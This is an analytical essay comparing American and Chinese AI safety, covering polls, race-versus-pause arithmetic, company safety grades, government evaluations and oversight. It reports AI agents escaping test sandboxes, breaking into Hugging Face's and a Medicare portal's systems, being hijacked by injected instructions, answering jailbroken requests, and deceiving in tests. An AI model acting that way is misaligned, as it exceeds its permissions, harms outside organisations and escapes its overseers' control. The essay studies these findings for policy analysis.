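Polls suggest that much of the world trusts neither government. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, by Ray, Vigers and Ritter, reports Gallup's latest surveys, conducted in more than 130 countries in 2025. Median approval was 36% for China's leadership and 31% for America's. Subtracting disapproval leaves China at −1 and the United States at −15, its lowest score on record. In 45% of countries, more people disapproved than approved of both leaderships. Only 29% had a positive balance for both.

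These figures don't show that the world would prefer to live under Chinese rule. Gallup asked about current leaders, and the answers can change quickly. German approval of American leadership fell by 39 points in one year. A median across countries also gives a small country as much weight as India.

Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) reports that people in most of 36 countries viewed China more favourably than the United States. Yet more people still said that the American government respects its citizens' freedoms than said the same of China's. That gap is shrinking. In Sweden, for example, the share who said the United States respects personal freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026. But across 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal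 or a fair amount, compared with 45% for China.

Whether people trust China or the United States more on AI depends heavily on which countries pollsters survey. In 12 mostly middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively and 35% trusted the United States (Pew Research Center, *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, 2026). A year earlier, in 25 different countries, the medians were 27% for China and 37% for the United States (Pew Research Center, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). In a third poll, of 18,000 people in 15 countries, most respondents thought China was ahead in AI capability, but China trailed on trust (Constantin, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, 2026).

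People might also trust a government to regulate chatbots but not trust it with a superintelligence. Still, these polls give little support to the claim that the rest of the world would obviously prefer American rule.

### Does the first builder get to rule?

Who commands the first powerful AI matters much less if others soon have one too. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of a race tend to combine:

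1. AI could, in principle, give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good for the United States to get that advantage first, other things being equal.
3. The United States can build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying to build it is the best way to make American values prevail, even after rivals react.

Someone can accept the first two and reject the others. Mateusz mainly doubts the third, because being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough to control it. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed to get the political results it wanted. Even the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have used Stone Age technology to drive off outsiders.

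These examples are limited evidence. The United States fought limited wars, and might have won them if it had accepted enormous costs and casualties. Outsiders have little to gain from ruling North Sentinel, as Mateusz partly acknowledges. A superintelligence might also make conquest easy, for instance by disabling an enemy's command systems without killing anyone. But China has a nuclear deterrent and a huge economy, which the Taliban lacked.

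Timing is another problem for the third claim. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes at length from the 2025 letter by the writer Dan Wang, who thinks China is behind in AI but not by years. If American companies built a superintelligence, Chinese companies would probably follow closely. Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, America could lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, and Washington did not use it to take over the Soviet Union.

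Wang's argument depends on how quickly AI improves itself. If a system went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within weeks, as some people in Silicon Valley expect, even a lead of a few months might be decisive. If that took five years, a rival six months behind would have powerful systems of its own long before the leader's became unbeatable. Mateusz adds that nobody knows what conditions rapid self-improvement requires or where it would stop.

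Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy Institute article, thinks history supports both sides. The Second World War would have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made so much difference during the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends partly on whether America and China are already in a struggle for survival.

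One commenter under *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* expects most of AI's strategic benefits to come from automating industry, where China has a better chance. This could shift the balance of power over years, but the losing side would still have nuclear weapons.

A race that produced no decisive winner could be worse than no race. Mateusz describes a new Cold War in which both countries have far more destructive weapons and neither dares to strike first, while proxy wars threaten to escalate. AI could also cause a catastrophe without giving anyone a reliable victory. A system able to wreck power grids and financial markets worldwide might be useless for making China adopt American values. Doubts that AI would give either country a decisive advantage therefore weaken the case for racing, but they don't mean that AI is much safer.

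A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out that people rarely get to choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI. A more realistic choice is whether China gets AGI three to six months after America or six to twelve months after.

### When racing breaks even

Whether America should race depends on how much worse a Chinese-led future would be and how much extra danger the race would create. An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh one against the other.

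Suppose someone values a future in which people lose control of AI at 0, a Chinese-led future at 60 and an American-led future at 100. The 60 means that this person would accept up to a 40% chance of people losing control of AI to get an American-led future instead of a guaranteed Chinese-led one.

Suppose that without a race, people lose control with probability 0.20. If they keep control, America is first with probability 0.6 and China with probability 0.4. A race raises the chance of losing control to 0.30, but America is now first nine times out of ten. The expected values are:

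- Without racing: 0.8 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60) = 0.8 × (60 + 24) = 67.2
- With racing: 0.7 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60) = 0.7 × (90 + 6) = 67.2

Racing cuts China's chance of being first from 40% to 10%, but it also raises the chance of losing control to 30%, and this extra danger cancels the entire benefit. If racing raised that chance to 31%, it would be a mistake.

The result changes a lot with the value of a Chinese-led future:

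| Value of a Chinese-led future | Without racing | With racing | Chance of losing control at which racing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2 | 63.7 | 44% |
| 60 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 30% |
| 90 | 76.8 | 69.3 | 22% |

Someone who thinks Chinese rule would be nearly as bad as losing control should favor racing even if it raises the danger from 20% to 43%, while someone who thinks it would be nearly as good as American rule should accept hardly any extra danger. These two could agree on every technical question and still want opposite policies. A person from a third country who valued American and Chinese rule equally, at 70, would gain nothing from America winning instead of China, so racing would only lower the expected value from 56 to 49.

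The value of an American-led future is just as uncertain. Suppose there is a one in four chance that somebody seizes permanent power in the United States, and that the result is no better than Chinese rule, which is valued at 60. An American-led future is then worth 90 on average, and racing is worth 60.9, less than the 62.4 for not racing.

Doubt that the first country to build the system would gain a decisive advantage also weakens the case for racing. Suppose that being first settles the future only half the time, and that otherwise the two countries share power in a world worth 80, whoever was first. An American win is then worth 90 and a Chinese one 70. Racing gives 61.6 and holding back gives 65.6, because an American win is now worth only 20 more than a Chinese one, while the risk of catastrophe is unchanged.

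China might also respond by speeding up. If a race raised America's chance of being first only from 60% to 75%, with the original values of 100 and 60, the expected value would be 63 with racing and 67.2 without it. Mateusz's third and fourth claims differ because a project that looks worthwhile if rivals do nothing can stop being worthwhile once they react.

A more elaborate calculation can favour racing. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (niplav, 2024) uses a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs to show the spread of results. Racing came out ahead, which surprised niplav. This method accounts for uncertainty within the ranges an author chooses, but it can't settle how bad Chinese rule would be or whether those ranges are right.

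All the calculations above assume that American and Chinese projects are equally likely to lose control. If Chinese projects were 10 percentage points more likely to do so, with or without a race, the original example would slightly favor racing, by 66.6 to 64.8. If American projects were more likely to lose control, it would favor not racing.

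## Safety practice and model behaviour in American and Chinese companies

In the last of those calculations, a ten-point difference between the two countries' chances of losing control was enough to make racing the better choice. Nobody has measured that difference, because the systems do not exist yet. The evidence has to come from what companies promise, how their current models behave in tests and what has gone wrong so far.

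### What the companies publish

Many AI companies now publish a safety framework that describes the dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, lists what these documents have in common. Companies set dates for tests, promise not to understate what a model can do and arrange some oversight from inside and outside the company. They also say when they would halt development because a model had gained a dangerous capability before the safeguards for it were ready. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

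OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have a safety framework, while Zhipu AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff drew on public documents, benchmark results and a questionnaire, which Zhipu and the four largest American developers returned. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, then graded each company in each area. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

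| Company | Home country | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D- |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | C- |
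| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one point. But Anthropic scores two points higher than xAI, so the spread among American companies is larger than the gap between the national averages. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) drew its main dividing line below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which put Meta and xAI in the lower group with the Chinese companies. The argument for preferring an American system because American developers are careful therefore depends on three companies. These grades give no reason to prefer a system built by xAI to one built by Zhipu.

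The column for existential safety matters most here, because it covers companies' plans for controlling very advanced AI, their monitoring of it and their research on the problem. No company scored above a D+. The reviewers called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate", which is fairly close to what Yudkowsky and Soares would say.

These grades are a poor guide to risk, partly because they depend on what companies disclose. A Chinese company that tested its models carefully but published nothing would probably still get an F for risk assessment. Companies also get credit for things that don't make a model easier to control, such as joining schemes that started in the West (the European Union's code of practice or reporting to the G7), answering the institute's own questionnaire, or endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The reviewers could also choose how much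 weight to give each indicator.

American companies tell outsiders more than Chinese ones do. With each major model they usually publish a system card, which reports test results and known faults. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, while Zhipu and Alibaba got a D and DeepSeek a D-. xAI, also American, did no better than Zhipu. The reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about misaligned behaviour in its models, and Zhipu with having some arrangements for responding to incidents.

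Chinese companies have also made promises. Some signed the safety commitments that came out of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. By October 2025 none of the Chinese signatories had kept them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which adds that compliance elsewhere was patchy too. DeepSeek stayed out of the second round of a separate set of Chinese industry commitments. That doesn't mean nobody there thinks about control. A recent DeepSeek paper, with the company's founder Liang Wenfeng among its authors, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", as Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or sending emails.)

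Outside testing exists in both countries. The institute's reviewers praised OpenAI for using a range of external testers and Anthropic for committing to third-party audits. In China, companies can register for safety assessments run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, according to the translation newsletter ChinAI. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published its own tests of frontier models for risks such as deception, self-replication and cyber offence. In 2025 it reported that no model had crossed any of its "red lines", the thresholds at which it thinks developers should stop.

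There is much less evidence about safety staff. The institute's reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Alibaba splits safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and the group's security team. ByteDance, another large Chinese developer, has a new safety department, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety group Concordia AI. Headcounts would be of little use even if every company published them, because what matters is whether safety staff can stop a project. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

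### The retreat from promises to pause

Of the promises a company can make, a promise to stop development bears most directly on loss of control. Anthropic had pledged not to train a more dangerous system unless it could make its safeguards adequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, in the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

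The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. One of its reviewers wrote that such changes have "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that this system of voluntary pledges has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

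Anthropic's condition makes some sense, because if a careful company pauses, a careless one may build the dangerous system first. But the condition lifts the pledge in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to skip tests. It also has little to do with China. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, so an American rival could release Anthropic from its obligation to pause just as easily as DeepSeek could.

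In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of these statements were conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. Nobody had said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

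This narrows the gap between American companies that have safety frameworks and Chinese companies that don't. A framework is still useful because it commits a company to look for dangerous capabilities, but it is less useful if the company can find one and continue development because a rival is close behind. A company can also pause development without having promised to.

### The same tests on models from both countries

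Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems, because a tester can give American and Chinese systems the same requests. The best-known comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

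Malicious instructions can hijack AI agents, leading them away from the task their user set. In tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in a simulated environment.

The models also differed in their resistance to jailbreaking, which means phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American reference models answered 8%.

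The American and Chinese models faced the same tests, and differences as large as 8% versus 94% are hard to explain by chance or by the evaluation's political purpose alone. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in Chinese systems, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also tested only one Chinese company, DeepSeek, which has since released a newer generation of models.

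In tests described by Just Security, American models refused nearly all requests for help with romance-investment frauds, while comparable Chinese models refused far fewer. Concern about safeguards also comes from within China, where a think tank with ties to the state found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

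Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives a newer example. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it together in July 2026, soon after its release. They report in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. It was much less good at them than the best American models:

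| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated attack on a company network, out of 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Software flaws for which the model achieved the most severe kind of exploit, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to find out how much the models could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. An ordinary criminal can therefore choose between a stronger American model that will often refuse and a weaker Chinese model that will usually help. For many purposes, the weaker model could be more dangerous. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October 2026 that Kimi was curbing cyber offence, so Moonshot may have improved on this since.

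All these results mainly concern misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a pathogen. They are much weaker evidence about whether a future model would pursue goals of its own. As with the ethics tests that MIRI discusses, a model could pass by refusing every request for malware and still be misaligned. The results bear on loss of control only indirectly, because a company that puts little effort into refusals may also put little effort into monitoring and containment.

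Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. A country's lead in refusing harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to whether it also leads in preventing loss of control. In August, Concordia AI reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

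Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, does not show a clear national pattern either. Chinese models have not done unusually badly on tests of it, and the most notorious case involved OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose flattery psychologically harmed some users.

### Does censorship teach a model to deceive?

Chinese developers train their models to meet political requirements that American developers don't face. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to "reflect socialist core values", as Remler (2026) explains in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Political requirements are also becoming part of China's technical standards for AI, according to HRIC (2026), an advocacy group for human rights in China.

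Some people suspect that training a model to censor itself might make it better at deceiving people in general. A model learns from its training text what happened around Tiananmen Square in 1989. If its developer then rewards it for denying or avoiding what it has learned, it gets practice at hiding things, and it could later use that skill to hide its own goals from its developers. If so, Chinese models would be harder to control because of where they were built.

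An audit of DeepSeek's models found politically sensitive material in their internal reasoning that was missing from the final answer or reworded there. This is decent evidence that the models sometimes withhold information they have.

Evidence that the habit spreads to other subjects is much harder to find. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes tests of an earlier Moonshot model in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English, and showed little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. If political training had made the model generally dishonest, the effect would probably not fade so much in other languages. But the model may not have been lying when it agreed with a talking point. It might have learned the official view from Chinese text, which would also explain why it repeats that view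 mostly in Chinese.

Direct tests of deception provide some evidence against the hypothesis. In one comparison of open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%. The only American models in the comparison were two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which deceived in 46.8% and 58.7% of cases. These results provide little evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's best systems, which were not in the comparison.

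LieCraft, a multiplayer game with hidden roles, measures how well models deceive. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 deceived best, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 came third, ahead of the other Chinese models. More capable models seemed to be better at lying, and censorship gave no visible advantage. All of these models are now old.

American companies also train their models to withhold knowledge, such as how to make methamphetamine. If practice at withholding knowledge makes a model deceptive, as the hypothesis holds, this safety training should have some of the same effect. Defenders of the hypothesis can fairly reply that refusing openly is honest, unlike giving a false account of history. But Chinese models often refuse too. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, tends to say that questions about Tiananmen are beyond its scope.

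In a proper test, researchers would train one copy of a model to censor political topics, leave another copy alone, and compare how well each deceives people about something unrelated, such as a bug in a program. Until someone does this, comparisons between finished models can't separate the effect of censorship from the other differences between the companies. Existing results don't support the idea that censored models are better liars, but there are too few to rule it out.

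### What changes when a company publishes its weights

The clearest difference between the two industries today is that China's leading developers publish the parameters of their best models, while leading American developers mostly keep theirs private. Tech Policy Press describes closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic competing with cheaper ones from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot that customers can run themselves.

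A developer that publishes a model's weights loses several safeguards. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more, until it stops refusing requests. The developer can't see what they ask it to do and can't ban them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of policy on open-weight AI, points out that the developer can't recall the model either. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can switch it off the same day, but a month after publishing the weights, there may be thousands of copies on other people's computers.

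The 94% and 8% in CAISI's jailbreaking results measure how easily a criminal who makes little effort could misuse the models. A more determined criminal could remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, so a high refusal rate protects people from determined criminals only when the model is closed.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes UK AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best cyber capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has an interest in this argument, but UK AISI does not. If open models trail closed ones by several months, a capability that American companies guard carefully this year may be available to everyone next year. Guarding it would still be useful, because people could fix vulnerable software in the meantime.

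The effect of open weights on the risk of losing control is less certain. A misaligned open-weight model could spread without escaping from its developer, because people would already have copied it widely. But outside researchers can examine an open model's parameters and test it without permission, so they might catch a problem that the developer of a closed model would miss or not disclose.

Open weights solve one problem that worries many Americans, because users can run a Chinese model entirely on American hardware and send no data to China. According to Semafor, the China technology specialist Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. That is right about spying on users, but it doesn't help with a user who wants to build a weapon, since that user would own the server.

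American companies also release open-weight models. OpenAI has released gpt-oss, and xAI has released Grok 2.5, as Towards AI's *TAI #167* reported at the time. Meta has released Llama, and Google has released Gemma. American developers usually release models weaker than their best, but a sufficiently capable one would be just as impossible to recall as a Chinese one. Chinese practice also varies. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, and China introduced new export controls on AI in October 2026, though Concordia AI judged in its newsletter that they would not end open-weight releases.

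A model's country of origin is currently a useful rough guide to its risk of misuse, because it correlates with whether the company publishes the model's weights. It would stop being useful if Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models or American companies started publishing theirs. It's also doubtful that any company would publish the weights of a system it believed could win a war.

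### Who reports failures, and whose models can fail

American companies have the worse public record of AI systems escaping from tests. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reported that models had escaped their testing environments. Some then broke into outside organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American research firm, said that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had also escaped from a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing software) developed by UK AISI. Moon (2026) reports in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* that the model gained access to the internet. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* notes that it did not try to breach any other company's website. The outcome was milder than in the American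 cases.

Frontier Security thought Kimi K3's escape was more worrying in another respect, because anyone can download the model, whereas at least some of the American models were unreleased or had reduced safeguards for the test. The firm's founder, Yaron Singer, said the missing guardrails made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". The researchers also warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same way out, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. That suggests the sandbox was partly to blame. Neither Moonshot nor UK AISI immediately commented, so the account comes from Frontier Security alone.

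Counting these incidents would not show that American AI is more dangerous, because the American companies reported their own failures, while the public learned about Kimi K3 from an outside firm. If an American company had 10 serious incidents a year and reported 8, while a Chinese company had 20 and reported 2, the American company would appear to have four times as many incidents when it actually had half as many. The real reporting rates are unknown, but the large difference in the grades for information sharing makes it likely that Chinese companies report a smaller share of their incidents.

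Remler argues that researchers have made the problem worse by looking almost exclusively at American developers, which exaggerates the risks of American technology and gives Chinese companies "a free pass". By June 2026, he says, the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models. He is probably right that people have examined Chinese models too little, but that is a reason to be unsure about them, not evidence that they are worse. Open weights partly make up for the lack of scrutiny, because anyone can test Kimi K3, whereas outsiders learn about the failures of an unreleased American model only if someone tells them.

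Differences in capability between American and Chinese AI also distort the comparison. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", in remarks that Thorbecke quotes from Reuters.

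A model's lack of ability could hide its developer's lack of care. Suppose an American model tries to break into outside systems in 2% of its runs, and a Chinese model, trained less carefully, tries in 8% (both rates are invented). In the simulated company network, the two best American models succeeded at least 60% of the time and Kimi K3 succeeded 10% of the time. At those success rates, the American model would do damage in at least 1.2% of its runs and the Chinese model in 0.8%, so the less careful developer would have the better record. If the Chinese model became as capable as the American one but was trained no more carefully, its figure would rise to at least 4.8%.

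Both models could just as well attempt damaging actions in 2% of runs. The Chinese model would then do damage in 0.2% of runs for now and 1.2% later, and there would be no hidden difference in care between the companies. The incident record alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

Xu's diagnosis is reasonable, but his remedy is strange, because Chinese companies can read American incident reports and test their own models for the same behaviour without first building something more dangerous. Thorbecke, who writes for Bloomberg, rejects acceleration in both countries. She also points out that Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, so similar failures may be inevitable there.

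A fairer comparison would match models by ability instead of by release date. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A fair comparison would therefore be with American models from the previous autumn. The gap in refusals would probably remain, since a model needs very little ability to refuse to help with fraud. The differences in escapes and deception might disappear, because those behaviours require more ability. Kimi K3's escape suggests that the best Chinese models are now capable enough for researchers to start testing this.

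## Would Washington or Beijing stop a dangerous project?

A careless company is less dangerous if its government would stop it in time. That requires someone to notice the danger and the news to reach a person with power who has a legal or practical way to intervene and is willing to use it.

A failure at any of these four steps lets the project continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in both countries notice a dangerous system half the time. In China, one warning in five reaches the leadership, which always acts on it. In the United States, four in five reach the government, which is able and willing to act on a quarter of them. Each government would then stop 10% of dangerous projects (0.5 × 0.2 × 1 in China and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 in the United States). When people did notice the danger, China would fail to stop the project because the warning didn't reach the leadership, while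 the United States would usually fail because the government couldn't or wouldn't act.

### Who would notice first?

The developer would usually notice trouble before any government did, but it can also be slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so a government relying on OpenAI for the news would have started a week late. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian Medicare data portal without permission, according to Báo Mới's *Ranh giới mong manh giữa phát triển trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

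Chinese experts admit to similar blind spots. Hu Naying works on safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the government think tank that runs safety assessments for Chinese companies. In Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu explains that an agent's misconduct can be hidden among many normal operations, so testers can't find it by reading the agent's final answer. A single test also misses whatever changes when a developer updates a model or gives it new tools. Hu grants that China's methods for testing models during development, and for testing dangerous autonomous abilities, still need work. The weakness in development testing matters because a model could escape at that stage.

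Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to Chinese intelligence, wants a national network that would use AI to spot technological, financial and biological threats in real time. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) summarises an article in which he wrote that institutions are lagging behind technology. The network is only a proposal, and pooling government data would not necessarily reveal what a company's unreleased model was doing.

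American developers let outsiders see somewhat more than Chinese developers do. Anthropic has also called for independent monitors inside AI companies, which China has not proposed, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report. This probably gives the United States a modest advantage in noticing a dangerous project, as long as the companies keep giving outsiders access. But monitors may not know what to look for. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at a Hong Kong forum that even the developers of the most advanced models might not foresee a system exceeding its limits, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

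### Would the news reach someone who could act?

In the United States, an employee whose managers ignore a warning can take it to a reporter. Coxon warned the public under his own name in September. On 24 November, Axios reported that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic considered some models too risky to release. According to OhmyNews' *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까*, one unnamed researcher said that models much smarter than people would be able to deceive them, and that many existing safeguards would then stop working.

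State law provides another route. California protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fifteen days is a long time if a system might be copying itself. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

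American companies also suppress bad news. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat within about a week of reporters exposing it. This is fairly good evidence that a free press can change a company's behaviour even when the employees with the most to say have been under pressure to keep quiet.

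A Chinese engineer who saw a danger would have to report it to a manager, a Party official or a regulator, and hope they passed it on. In principle this could be faster than persuading a newspaper, and the official would not have to sort a real warning from dozens of public ones. But every person in the chain has a reason to understate the problem, especially if it arose while they were in charge.

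At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese authorities suppressed an early warning and were slow to alert the public. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat about patients with what looked like SARS. Police summoned him on 3 January and made him sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. On 14 January China's top health official gave provincial colleagues a grim assessment in a confidential teleconference, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained. Xi did not warn the public until 20 January. Li died of the disease in February, and in March China's National Supervisory Commission found that the police had acted improperly.

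Yet on 23 January, three days after Xi's warning, the authorities locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. Few governments would have been able or willing to do that. Officials had caused the delay by punishing a doctor for speaking and then withholding the news. Those few weeks led to many deaths, and a similar delay with a superintelligence could leave nobody able to intervene.

One case from a public health office in Wuhan can't show how often Chinese officials hide bad news, or whether an AI company in Hangzhou would do the same. Chinese officials might also find it awkward to report a loss of control over AI in China, because the Party's own press has treated loss of control as an American failing. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), an article on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, blamed the Hugging Face attack on America's lack of attention to safety.

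Some Chinese experts want better incident reporting. Hu wants better procedures for reporting safety incidents, and Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called at the Hong Kong forum for mandatory reporting. If developers had to report within hours and faced a penalty for failing to, honest engineers would have less to fear. But if officials also punished a company for the incident itself, other companies would have a reason to hide theirs.

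### What could each government legally do?

China has more control over what reaches the public. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials can delay a registration, so registration works much like a licence. CNA notes that companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished writing these rules.

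However, the rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. Regulators therefore have strong powers over a chatbot that might embarrass the Party, but much weaker powers over an unreleased system that might escape from a laboratory. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a People's Daily essay published on 1 December, Zhang (2026) called for safety requirements at every stage from development to retirement, market-access controls on high-risk AI, and better registration of algorithms. Zhang runs a provincial academy of social sciences, so his essay is not a policy announcement, though it shows which ideas are acceptable in the Party's main newspaper.

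The fullest official account of the danger is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which the national standards committee TC260 published on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance. The committee writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human control. The first version, published in 2024, warned that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

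Version 3.0 is also more practical than its predecessors. It sorts risks into five grades, and an appendix on agents recommends that operators give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, and revoke an agent's credentials when they retire it. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* compares these measures to the way an organisation hires, supervises and dismisses staff. They are sensible precautions against an agent that exceeds its instructions, but would be much less useful against one that could steal another agent's credentials.

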